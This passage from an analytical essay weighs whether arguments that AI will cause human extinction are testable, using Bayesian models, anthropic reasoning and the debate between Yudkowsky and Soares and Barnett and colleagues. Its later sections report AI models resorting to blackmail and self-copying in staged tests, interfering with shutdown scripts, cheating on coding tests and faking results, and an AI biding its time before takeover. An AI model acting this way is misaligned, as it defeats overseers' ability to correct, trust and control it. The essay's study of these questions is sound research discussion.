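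In the same discussion, Kokotajlo described an observation that would change his mind. He expects progress to be continuous but fast, and he does not expect to see an AI scheme against its developer, take over a data centre and cause further trouble before anyone catches it. If he expected several such incidents before a takeover could succeed, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength. Serious failures that people catch and survive would therefore support Barak's view of how the danger develops. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because successful alignment and successful concealment would both produce it.

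### What each side needs to be true about takeoff

The reply by Barnett and colleagues requires more than the gradual takeoff Christiano expects. The intermediate stage must last long enough for people to find and correct faults, the faults must appear in the AI systems of that stage, and the corrections must still work in stronger systems. If it takes four months to notice a problem, understand it, fix it and test the fix, a one-year intermediate stage allows three rounds and a three-year stage allows nine. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that argues for concern about AI risk, estimates that three years of work with near-human AGI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. This is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, but it is reasonable to expect some reduction.

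The history from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can correct faults they see in systems they control. It cannot show that the corrections would hold in a system with a real opportunity to take over, because none of those models had that opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that good behaviour in a weak AI is a poor guide to its behaviour once it could win, and that an AI with bad intentions waits until it is likely to succeed. The argument does not require a fast takeoff, although one would strengthen it by leaving fewer chances to correct mistakes. Their case is also stronger because the test recurs. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review* compares alignment to a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each new generation of superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that ten generations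 in a row are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

### A race between evidence and the point of no return

A simple model with illustrative numbers, not estimates, shows how these assumptions affect the time available. It assumes that the danger is real, that decisive evidence of it arrives at a constant rate of m a year, and that the point of no return arrives independently at a constant rate of k a year. The average wait is then 1/m years for the evidence and 1/k years for the point of no return.

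The probability density for evidence arriving at time t, with the point of no return still ahead, is m·e^(−mt) × e^(−kt). Adding this up over all future times gives

probability that evidence comes first = m/(m + k)

If m = 0.25 and k = 0.10, the average wait is four years for the evidence and ten years for the point of no return, and the evidence comes first with probability 0.25/0.35, or 71 percent.

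Society also needs time to react. Suppose it needs two years. If the evidence arrives before the point of no return, the probability that at least two years remain is e^(−2k), or 82 percent. Multiplying this by the 71 percent chance that the evidence arrives first gives a 58 percent chance that it arrives in time to be useful.

| Evidence rate m | Point-of-no-return rate k | Reaction time | Evidence first | Evidence in time |
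|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 years | 71% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 years | 83% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 year | 71% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2 years | 93% | 89% |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 2 years | 71% | 26% |

On these numbers, halving the reaction time helps almost as much as doubling the rate at which evidence arrives. A sceptic who accepts all of this can still be fairly calm. If they think there is only a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, they would put the chance that it is real and the evidence doesn't arrive in time at 10 percent of 42 percent, or about 4 percent.

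The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. If only dangerous systems can supply decisive evidence, that evidence can't arrive until they exist, when the point of no return is also much closer. The last row of the table shows the effect of multiplying both rates by five. Evidence still comes first 71 percent of the time, but the chance that it comes in time falls from 58 to 26 percent, because the two-year delay is now as long as the average wait for the point of no return.

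In the extreme case, the decisive evidence is the first takeover attempt itself. The longer the AI waits to improve its odds, the less likely people are to survive and learn from the attempt. If it acts with a 23 percent chance of success, people have a 77 percent chance of surviving with proof of the danger, but if it waits until its chance is 95 percent, theirs falls to 5 percent. Barak expects growing failures, which amounts to claiming that m is high well before k rises. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that weak systems will provide plenty of evidence but deny that it would be decisive about strong ones.

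### What survival so far can show

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to observe it. So anyone who checks the record of such forecasts will find that all have failed so far, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation limit what the observer can find.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such effects make people underestimate the risk of disasters. They imagine a supervolcano with a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and give humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. There is then a 50 percent chance that no eruption occurs, and a 5 percent chance that one occurs and humanity survives. Survivors would find an eruption in their past in only 5 of 55 cases, or 1 in 11, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5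 times the frequency they observe. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in the historical record when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues apply the point to an argument about particle accelerators. The physicists Hut and Rees had reasoned that collisions in accelerators must be safe because stronger natural collisions had struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed the opposite.

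Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 1 in 11 but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence of a low risk. As a new example, suppose people look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and ask whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. Among survivors, a single eruption is 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is 0.14 percent at the higher rate and 39 percent at the lower one, which favours the lower rate by a factor of 281. Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency of 1 in 11 is a good guide to the eruption rate in this example.

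Thomas argues that it doesn't matter that people could not have observed their own extinction, using the example of a Martian who studies the Earth but is not endangered by its volcanoes. The Martian would treat Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise.

The dispute is still open. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes a choice between treating the existence of life as evidence and taking it for granted. Someone who takes survival for granted drops the factor of 281 and keeps only the 3.9, so the higher rate looks more likely. Thomas has the better argument, because this person is ignoring a relevant fact they know.

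Even on his account, survival so far is weak evidence about AI, because humanity has not yet lived alongside a system that could take over the world. Survival is much stronger evidence about natural risks such as volcanoes and asteroids, which humanity has lived with for about 200,000 years. Thomas reports that a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found that this record supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. For AI, suppose a concerned person would have given a 98 percent chance that humanity would still be here today, and a sceptic 99.9 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.98, so survival should lower someone's confidence in the concerned view only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

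Survival would become informative once AI was strong enough to succeed in a takeover. If the chance of catastrophe in each year after that was 20 percent on the concerned view and almost zero on the sceptical view, five safe years would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.8⁵, or 0.33. That would lower confidence in the concerned view from 50 to 25 percent. Confidence would fall less in a version of the view in which AI waits for a better opportunity. People would have to build such systems and live alongside them for five years to collect even this much evidence.

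## The charge that arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable

If the decisive evidence may come too late, sceptics can fairly ask why anyone should believe the forecast now. Barnett and colleagues think there is little reason to. Their target is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI trained with anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

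1. A prediction about future AI is credible only if it follows from a theory that evidence supports.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about AI weaker than superintelligence.
3. Whenever new evidence seemed to contradict the theory, its defenders said afterwards that the two had always been compatible.
4. The theory therefore deserves little credence.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to have passed some test before a hostile superintelligence exists. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of one. They think the theory has faced no such test, so they compare it to theology rather than to a failed scientific hypothesis. Belief in a flat Earth, they say, is false but not theological, because it at least starts from observations.

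Barnett had already made a version of the charge in an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Several people there seemed to him to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent unless the world pauses development, while he put it below 20 percent. He objected that they were so confident yet made so few novel predictions about the years before extinction. He argued that someone whose model of the world supports sweeping claims should be able to use it to predict something else that others can check. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint in 2023, asking what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

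### Untestable, unsupported and false

Popper denied that an untestable theory must be false, and some readers of the essay take the same line. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply to it, accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but not that this makes them wrong. (The reply is fairly optimistic all the same, and expects iterative development to solve alignment.)

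The fact that a claim can't be tested is not evidence that it is false. If nobody can test before 2040 whether AI will cause extinction between 2040 and 2050, then the claim that it will and the claim that it won't are both untestable until then. Treating untestability as evidence of falsehood would count against both claims, even though one of them must be true.

A lack of good arguments is a slightly different matter. A participant in one online debate imagined someone proposing a wild idea about the planets before anyone had a telescope, and defending it with convoluted philosophy. The participant argued that a listener who rejects the idea should do so because it was unlikely to begin with, since a bad argument is no reason to believe or disbelieve it. Another participant objected that the reader does learn something when the foremost experts write a whole book and the evidence in it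 is still poor.

How much an unconvincing book should change a reader's estimate of the danger depends on what the book would have contained if the danger were real. Suppose a reader starts at 20 percent and thinks the book had a 40 percent chance of containing compelling evidence if the danger is real, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. An unconvincing book then has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or 0.67, and lowers the estimate to about 14 percent. A reader who thinks compelling evidence could not exist yet in either case should hardly change their estimate.

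Others reject the demand for empirical support altogether. In the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one participant argues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its developers during training, a superhuman AI might think of it too. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts only experiments, but it shows only that such deception is possible. A probability of 80 or 90 percent requires a reason to think it likely.

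Barnett drew the line in about the same place. A defender of MIRI pointed out that people inferred from birds, long before anyone built an aeroplane, that human flight was possible. Barnett had no objection to using this kind of reasoning to argue that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to using it to support a probability above 80 percent.

### Predicting the end without the middle

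According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict exactly when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a person can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves.

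Critics use examples of their own to argue that knowing an endpoint usually reveals something about the path to it, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say beforehand where in the sky it will appear. People who expected a new virus to infect millions within five months also had an idea of how many it would infect within two.

Barnett also thought the chess comparison assumed too much, namely that humanity and AI are players in a game only one can win, and that the AI wants to win it. A more basic difference is that people trust forecasts about atoms and chess because they have watched many atoms decay and many games end, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation build a superintelligence. The point about endpoints therefore weakens the demand for intermediate predictions, but someone still has to show that this endpoint is predictable.

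### Earlier predictions, and whom they were against

Kokotajlo says that concerned people did make earlier predictions, and plenty of them, but mostly in disagreement with opponents who have since changed their minds. Some of those opponents thought AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. Others expected AI to consist of separate tools rather than unified agents that pursue goals. As Kokotajlo tells it, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both claims. He says that as evidence for AGI accumulated, the critics conceded that it was coming and began to call the claim that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable.

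Barnett said he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made detailed forecasts for the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his views were much like MIRI's, only less extreme. This suggests that the charge is partly about how people present a theory, since people with similar ideas may not all state them in a form that others can check.

MIRI's own record is mixed. One reader went through its first blog post, from 2007, and found claims that an AI can, for example, earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Several have aged well, but no AI's failure could have refuted them, because a later AI might still have succeeded.

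The more specific expectations were less accurate. Critics recall that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write an AI that would then improve itself, and that he dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks this criticism is too harsh, because better algorithms account for about half of the progress in recent decades. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects negative parts of the record for readers who know only the positive ones. Its writer had planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but came to doubt that the chosen examples could support such a general claim.

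A correct prediction does not support one view over another that implies the same thing. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing reward hacking, in which an AI collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a participant responds by citing a 1998 paper, published before MIRI existed. In it, researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a target, rewarding it for riding towards the target but not penalising it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive forwards and backwards along one straight stretch. Researchers who had no particular fear of extinction already knew that reward hacking happens, so the likelihood ratio between their view and MIRI's for this evidence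 is close to 1.

Kokotajlo's history therefore answers the charge that the theory never made a testable prediction, but it is a weak reply to Barnett, who also expects powerful AI. The two sides now disagree about whether that AI will have lethal goals, and an accurate forecast of its arrival is little evidence either way.

### Explanations after the fact

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also write that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, which is what the theory "would most naturally predict". The rarity of such cases counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them, and in that case it is testable. To maintain both complaints, Barnett and colleagues have to show that the theory's defenders changed their account of what it predicts.

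They offer two possible explanations. Either Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything. They point out that neither man foresaw language models or predicted that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly.

The LessWrong user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. explains the missing plots by arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This is a sensible auxiliary assumption of the kind Duhem described, and it follows from the general idea of an agent that pursues its goals. S.K. answers the complaint about fitting the theory to events afterwards only by saying that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. That may be true, but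 it does not show what anyone predicted in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim support from present AI. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of bad behaviour that, they say, look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human rather than alien. Whoever is right, people who count an observation in favour of a theory must accept that its absence would have counted against it. This follows from the rules of probability:

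prior = P(E) × (posterior if E happens) + P(not E) × (posterior if E does not happen)

Suppose someone thinks the theory has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that bad behaviour E has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The overall chance of E is then 75 percent. If E appears, their confidence in the theory rises to 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent. If it doesn't, their confidence falls to 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. The weighted average, 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, is the original 50 percent, so nobody can expect the evidence to raise their confidence on average.

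One critic doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares follow this rule, and is fairly sure they would not have changed their minds if none of the six behaviours had ever appeared. If the critic is right, they hold their belief for other reasons and the examples only illustrate it. One of MIRI's defenders sees nothing wrong with that, because people can also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem without observing anything new.

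Another participant listed observations that had increased their concern, mostly that other researchers kept giving poor reasons for hope. From this, the participant predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That is a real prediction, but a sceptic who thinks developers can manage without such a theory would expect the same.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about other things. When others discussing the essay by Barnett and colleagues suggested that his salary gave him a reason to stay worried, he pointed out that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be a problem and told a supporter who had been funding a rush to build AI. In the early 2020s he decided that alignment research would not finish in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. Both changes made him more pessimistic, so they don't show what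 would make him less so. Barnett said in the same discussion that he had formed his views before he had a company that could profit from them, but neither man's finances can show whether the theory is testable.

### Is falsifiability relative to a rival?

Kokotajlo's deeper objection is that a theory can only be unfalsifiable relative to another theory. If both predict the same observations until some date, nothing that happens before then can favour either one. So if the claim that powerful AI will kill everyone is untestable until the very end, so is the claim that equally powerful AI will turn out fine. A sceptic in that position should say that they consider catastrophe unlikely for other reasons and don't expect the coming evidence to change their mind.

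Another participant in that discussion answered with the example of the Second Coming. On the ordinary definition, the claim that Jesus will never return is falsifiable and the claim that he will return some day is not. His return would refute the first claim, but no number of days without it can refute the second.

Kokotajlo replied that believers must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each uneventful day counts slightly against their belief. If they give a return a probability of p each day, n uneventful days have a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the ratio for ten years without a return is about 0.69, which lowers confidence from 50 to 41 percent. Believers who refuse to give dates can make p as small as they like and keep the ratio close to 1.

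Each of them is partly right. As Kokotajlo says, an observation that tests one view always tests its rival, because a likelihood ratio of 4 for one is a ratio of 1/4 for the other. But the possible results can differ greatly in strength. Sceptics who say that AI will never cause a catastrophe could be decisively refuted, while evidence against people who expect one some day can only build up slowly. This would be to the sceptics' credit if the refutation could come early, but it would be the catastrophe itself, so their claim is falsifiable but can't be checked in time.

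Kokotajlo's argument also requires that the two views give an observation the same probability, not just that both allow it. A blue sky is consistent with a theory that allows any colour of sky, but it is stronger evidence for a theory that predicted blue. Perhaps the concerned view gave only a 50 percent chance that chatbots as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and the sceptical view gave 90 percent. Friendly chatbots then have a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or 0.56, which lowers confidence in the concerned view from 50 to 36 percent.

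This is probably the best way to understand the complaint about explanations after the fact. A vague theory is hard to refute, but it loses credibility relative to a more specific rival whenever the rival turns out to be right. The loss in this example is moderate, and much smaller than the word "unfalsifiable" suggests. Sceptics also gain credibility only if they would have given the 90 percent beforehand. A sceptic who explains friendly chatbots only afterwards is in no better position than Yudkowsky and Soares.

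### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their case with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Either generosity or a plot to poison everyone would explain the cookies, and one could even say that most possible motives for sharing them are not generous. Still, nobody takes the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence. They think people should respond the same way to the suggestion that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous plans.

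This confidence in the coworker comes almost entirely from the prior, which is based on long experience of coworkers. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners are as likely as anyone else to bring cookies. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this coworker is a poisoner stays at one in a million. If poisoners were 20 times as likely to bring cookies, the chance would still be only about 1 in 50,000.

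Nobody has experience with superintelligence, so people start from very different priors. The table shows how much friendly behaviour would lower someone's estimate of the probability that an AI has dangerous goals, for three likelihood ratios.

| Prior | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

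Yudkowsky and Soares think the ratio is close to 1, because developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, whatever the chatbots' underlying goals. If they are right, someone who starts at 90 percent and someone who starts at 1 percent could both talk to friendly chatbots for years, and their estimates would barely get closer.

The argument then turns to prior probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most possible goals related to role-playing, even friendly role-playing, would end badly if an AI pursued them hard enough. If this claim rests only on counting possible goals, the cookie example is a good objection to it. Most conceivable motives for baking are sinister or bizarre, but a normal upbringing makes a few ordinary ones far more likely than the rest. Similarly, how likely an AI is to have a given goal depends on which goals training tends to produce.

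Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced results nobody could easily have foreseen, such as the human taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could influence behaviour only through the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They say a closer comparison is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too.

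A participant in the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replies that developers can change every parameter but don't know what each one should be. In practice they choose a fairly simple scoring rule and let an automatic procedure set the parameters. This weakens the claim that developers have fine control, but it doesn't show that the resulting goals would be lethal, so a wide range of priors remains defensible.

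The office staff can also learn from experience in a way that people can't with AI. Each time they eat the cookies and stay well, they gain a little evidence that the baker is harmless. A thousand harmless batches would be strong evidence against an ordinary poisoner, but weak evidence against one who is waiting to poison everybody at once at the annual party. Barnett and colleagues have the ordinary poisoner in mind, while Yudkowsky and Soares have the patient one. The patient poisoner is a more complicated hypothesis, and it is absurd for a coworker. Whether it is absurd for an AI depends on whether a capable agent with bad goals would see a reason to wait.

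### Who has to prove what

When evidence changes neither side's view, each tends to say that the other has the burden of proof. The phrase can refer to what people should believe or to what they should do in the meantime, and the two are easy to confuse.

One participant in the wider debate places the burden of proof on anyone who claims a 90 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and also on anyone who claims that the risk is negligible. On this view, people who say "at least 5 percent", or that they don't know, need less support. This seems fair, although people who say "I don't know" have to turn that into a probability before they can use Bayes' rule.

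A critic of MIRI would set a stricter standard and ask for earlier signs, because many people have predicted doom and been wrong. Anyone who had believed them without such signs would have sold their possessions repeatedly for nothing. That record is a good reason to give such claims a low prior as a class. Kokotajlo doubts that AI belongs in the class. He compares the situation to a dog in a burning room, where observers can see the fire grow and the heat rise and disagree only about whether the dog will die. He thinks the disagreement depends on which comparison fits better, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle that.

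S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of committing genocide and an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia, and argues that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. Barnett put the risk below 20 percent and favoured going ahead, because he expected AI to greatly reduce mortality and make people much richer, and he thought a pause would hardly reduce the risk. The two could agree on the exact probability and still disagree about whether to wait. A higher standard of evidence cannot settle that, because they differ over how much harm a delay would do and how much good would come of it.

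### The same test for sceptical claims

Koçak and colleagues found that, within any one topic, the optimists and pessimists among their podcast guests drew on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They saw little sign of the contest between evidence and theory that sceptics often describe. The finding concerns only the kinds of premise the guests used, not whether the premises were true.

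LeCun's argument that gradual, iterative development can manage the catastrophic risks combines a premise that is hard to falsify with one that is testable. The first is that countermeasures have appeared after every technological breakthrough in history. This sounds empirical, but without a time limit it resembles the claim that an AI can be charismatic, because a countermeasure that hasn't appeared could still appear later. The second is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. Measuring how long the leading developer stays ahead would test this premise.

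The claim that iteration will keep AI safe has more direct support than the theory it opposes, because developers have made their models more controllable. But almost any result can be made to fit the claim. If developers find a fault and fix it, iteration has worked. If they find none, the system seems safe, and if they can't yet fix a fault, the work is still in progress. Only a disaster that nobody could correct would contradict the claim outright, and that would come too late. S.K. points to the AI 2027 scenario, in which the developer improves its models step by step but misses a dangerous fault because researchers can no longer read the AI's reasoning. The scenario is fiction and shows only how iteration could fail, but it suggests watching for signs that researchers are losing the ability to read an AI's reasoning.

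The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will stay a normal technology. That claim needs a date too, because someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy over decades can explain a year of rapid change as a local exception. The table gives versions of these claims that an observation could count against, with thresholds that are only illustrative.

| Sceptical claim | Version with a date | Settled by |
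|---|---|---|
| Iteration will keep AI safe | Each leading developer's best public model will cheat less often on the same independent tests in 2028 than in 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Nobody will gain a decisive lead | No developer will stay more than a year ahead of its closest competitor on an agreed set of tests before 2030 | End of 2029 |
| AI will stay a normal technology | US output per person will not grow by 10 percent in any year before 2036 | Early 2036 |

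The claim about cheating would produce an answer first. Sceptics can't assume that cheating will fall, since METR detected more of it by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. If detected cheating does fall, a concerned person could say that the models had learned to hide it, so the claim should also require that evaluators could have detected concealed cheating. If it rises, sceptics can say that cheating on tests is very different from killing people. They would be right, but they should then name a fault whose persistence would worry them.

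The growth claim may be settled too late, because on a short timeline the point of no return could come before 2036, when growth might still look ordinary. An economic boom would also count mainly against slow timelines, so a sceptic who lost that bet could still expect people to remain in control.

Barnett's own view is also hard to check early. He expects the main risks to come from slow changes, such as cultural drift, long after people have gradually handed control to AI and stopped doing most work. He doubts that anyone can solve those problems beforehand. The next decade might go exactly as he expects without showing whether he was right to accept the handover.

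## What the behaviour of present AI systems can test

Both camps cite the behaviour of present AI systems as evidence about later, more capable ones. This requires showing that a behaviour occurs, what causes it, and that it would carry over to a system that could succeed in a takeover. Experiments can settle much about what present systems do, but they reveal far less about whether the behaviour would carry over, because nobody can run them on a system capable of a takeover.

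### Six cases and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their evidence in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They list six cases:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes, tried to write self-spreading malware and resorted to blackmail in tests.
2. In an invented scenario, nine of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person, or acted out the choice, rather than accept an update.
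3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
4. The model Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would behave alike in ordinary conversation, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for differences in unusual situations. They consider the harm chatbots do to vulnerable users an especially clear example of such a difference. Chatbots readily say that feeding a person's delusions is harmful, yet they do it, so simple ignorance can't be the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a chatbot may in some sense lose access to this knowledge hours into a conversation.

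Barnett and colleagues think the same six cases point to human drives. They note that Hitler was a real person and that the other behaviours are just as human. They add that such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite jailbreaks, which are inputs that users design to make a model break its rules. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to work in an environment where inputs are chosen to trip it up.

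The human reading is a good answer to the claim that AI drives are alien, but a weaker one to the claim that they are dangerous, because a person who blackmails colleagues would be dangerous with unlimited power. Barnett and colleagues argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. That argument requires AIs to resemble people in general, but in the six cases they resemble people behaving badly.

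How often AI models behave harmfully depends on the situation. Nine of ten models chose to kill in one invented scenario, while millions of people use chatbots every day and hardly ever see such behaviour. Neither frequency is enough to estimate the chance that a stronger AI would do harm, because that also depends on how often it would meet situations like the invented one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples that look less human. Conversations between language models can turn into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. These examples fit alien drives better than blackmail does, but strange drives need not be lethal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange drives might still reject chances to seize power,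 but he shares their alarm at having to rely on that.

### What the experiments measured

*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* describes a staged test in 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 that a newer model would replace it, and gave it fictional emails with compromising information about the engineer responsible. According to Anthropic's own account, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself. It sometimes turned to blackmail, or tried to steal a copy of itself, when it had no ethical option and had been instructed to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. In the released version such actions were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models.

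The test therefore shows that this combination of threat and instruction can produce blackmail. It doesn't show how often blackmail would occur without them.

A year later, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Its researchers also described attempts to correct the behaviour. This explanation is testable. If such stories are the cause, training that outweighs them should reduce blackmail even in scenarios unlike those used in the training. If the model has a general drive to preserve itself, the improvement is more likely to be limited to familiar scenarios.

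Confusion is another possible cause. In one shutdown experiment, models working on ten easy maths problems came across a script that would turn them off, and some interfered with it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, looked into this with a colleague who read the models' written reasoning. They found that the models were trying to finish the maths or wondered whether the script was the real task. This still counts as resisting shutdown, but a clearer instruction might stop it, whereas a fixed drive to survive would be harder to remove.

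Cohen, in *AIs are Sycophantic Blithering Idiots*, complains that an experiment of this kind had no control. He believes the models would be just as likely to replace themselves, against instructions, with an AI they had been told was better. Researchers could check by threatening an unrelated program in the same scenario. If a model interfered in 60 of 100 runs when it was threatened and in 55 of 100 when the other program was, self-preservation would be needed to explain only about 5 of the 60.

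Cheating is better established because it turns up in tests not designed to provoke it. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. According to the summary, about 25 of them involved deception, and five involved actions that could fool a user even on closer review. But 25 of 44 is a share of known misbehaviour, so it doesn't measure how often agents deceive people in general.

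### How far two cases should change an opinion

Bayes' rule can show how much cheating and blackmail by AI systems should change a person's view of AI risk. Here, the concerned view is that present training methods produce drives that would be lethal in a much stronger AI. The sceptical view is that they produce roughly human dispositions, with faults that developers can correct. The table shows how a person who initially gives each view a 50 percent chance should respond to each observation under several illustrative estimates.

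| Observation | Probability on concerned view | Probability on sceptical view | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in concerned view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Blackmail in a staged test | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| Blackmail in a staged test | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Blackmail in a staged test | 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% |
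| Blackmail in a staged test | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |

Developers reward coding models for passing tests, so anyone who knows about reward hacking should expect some cheating, whichever view of AI risk they hold. When models do cheat, only sceptics who thought it would be easy to make them honest lose much credibility.

How much the blackmail result counts as evidence depends almost entirely on the estimates. It is strong evidence for someone who thinks a model with human-like dispositions would very rarely resort to blackmail, but no evidence for someone who expects any model trained on stories about evil AI to act like one when researchers set up the scenario. The last row covers an AI that waits until it can win. Such an AI might avoid blackmail in what could be a test, so a blackmail attempt would count slightly against that version of the concerned view.

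The same result can therefore leave a reasonable person with a probability anywhere from 40 to 88 percent. Repeating the experiment would make people more certain that blackmail occurs, but it would not narrow this range. To narrow it, both sides would have to write down their probabilities before a new kind of experiment and explain how they arrived at them.

### Whether behaviour carries over

The table also depends on the assumption that behaviour in present systems bears directly on the drives of later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against assuming this, because a future AI might modify itself, or developers might switch to algorithms that have little in common with today's.

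Let r be the probability that present behaviour is informative about later systems. If it isn't, assume that the observation E is equally probable on both views. Then

P(E given a view) = r × P(E given the view and carry-over) + (1 − r) × P(E without carry-over)

If r = 0.3 and the probability of blackmail without carry-over is 50 percent, the estimate falls from 70 to 56 percent on the concerned view (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50) and rises from 40 to 47 percent on the sceptical view (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 50). The likelihood ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.19, so observing blackmail raises confidence in the concerned view from 50 to 54 percent instead of 64.

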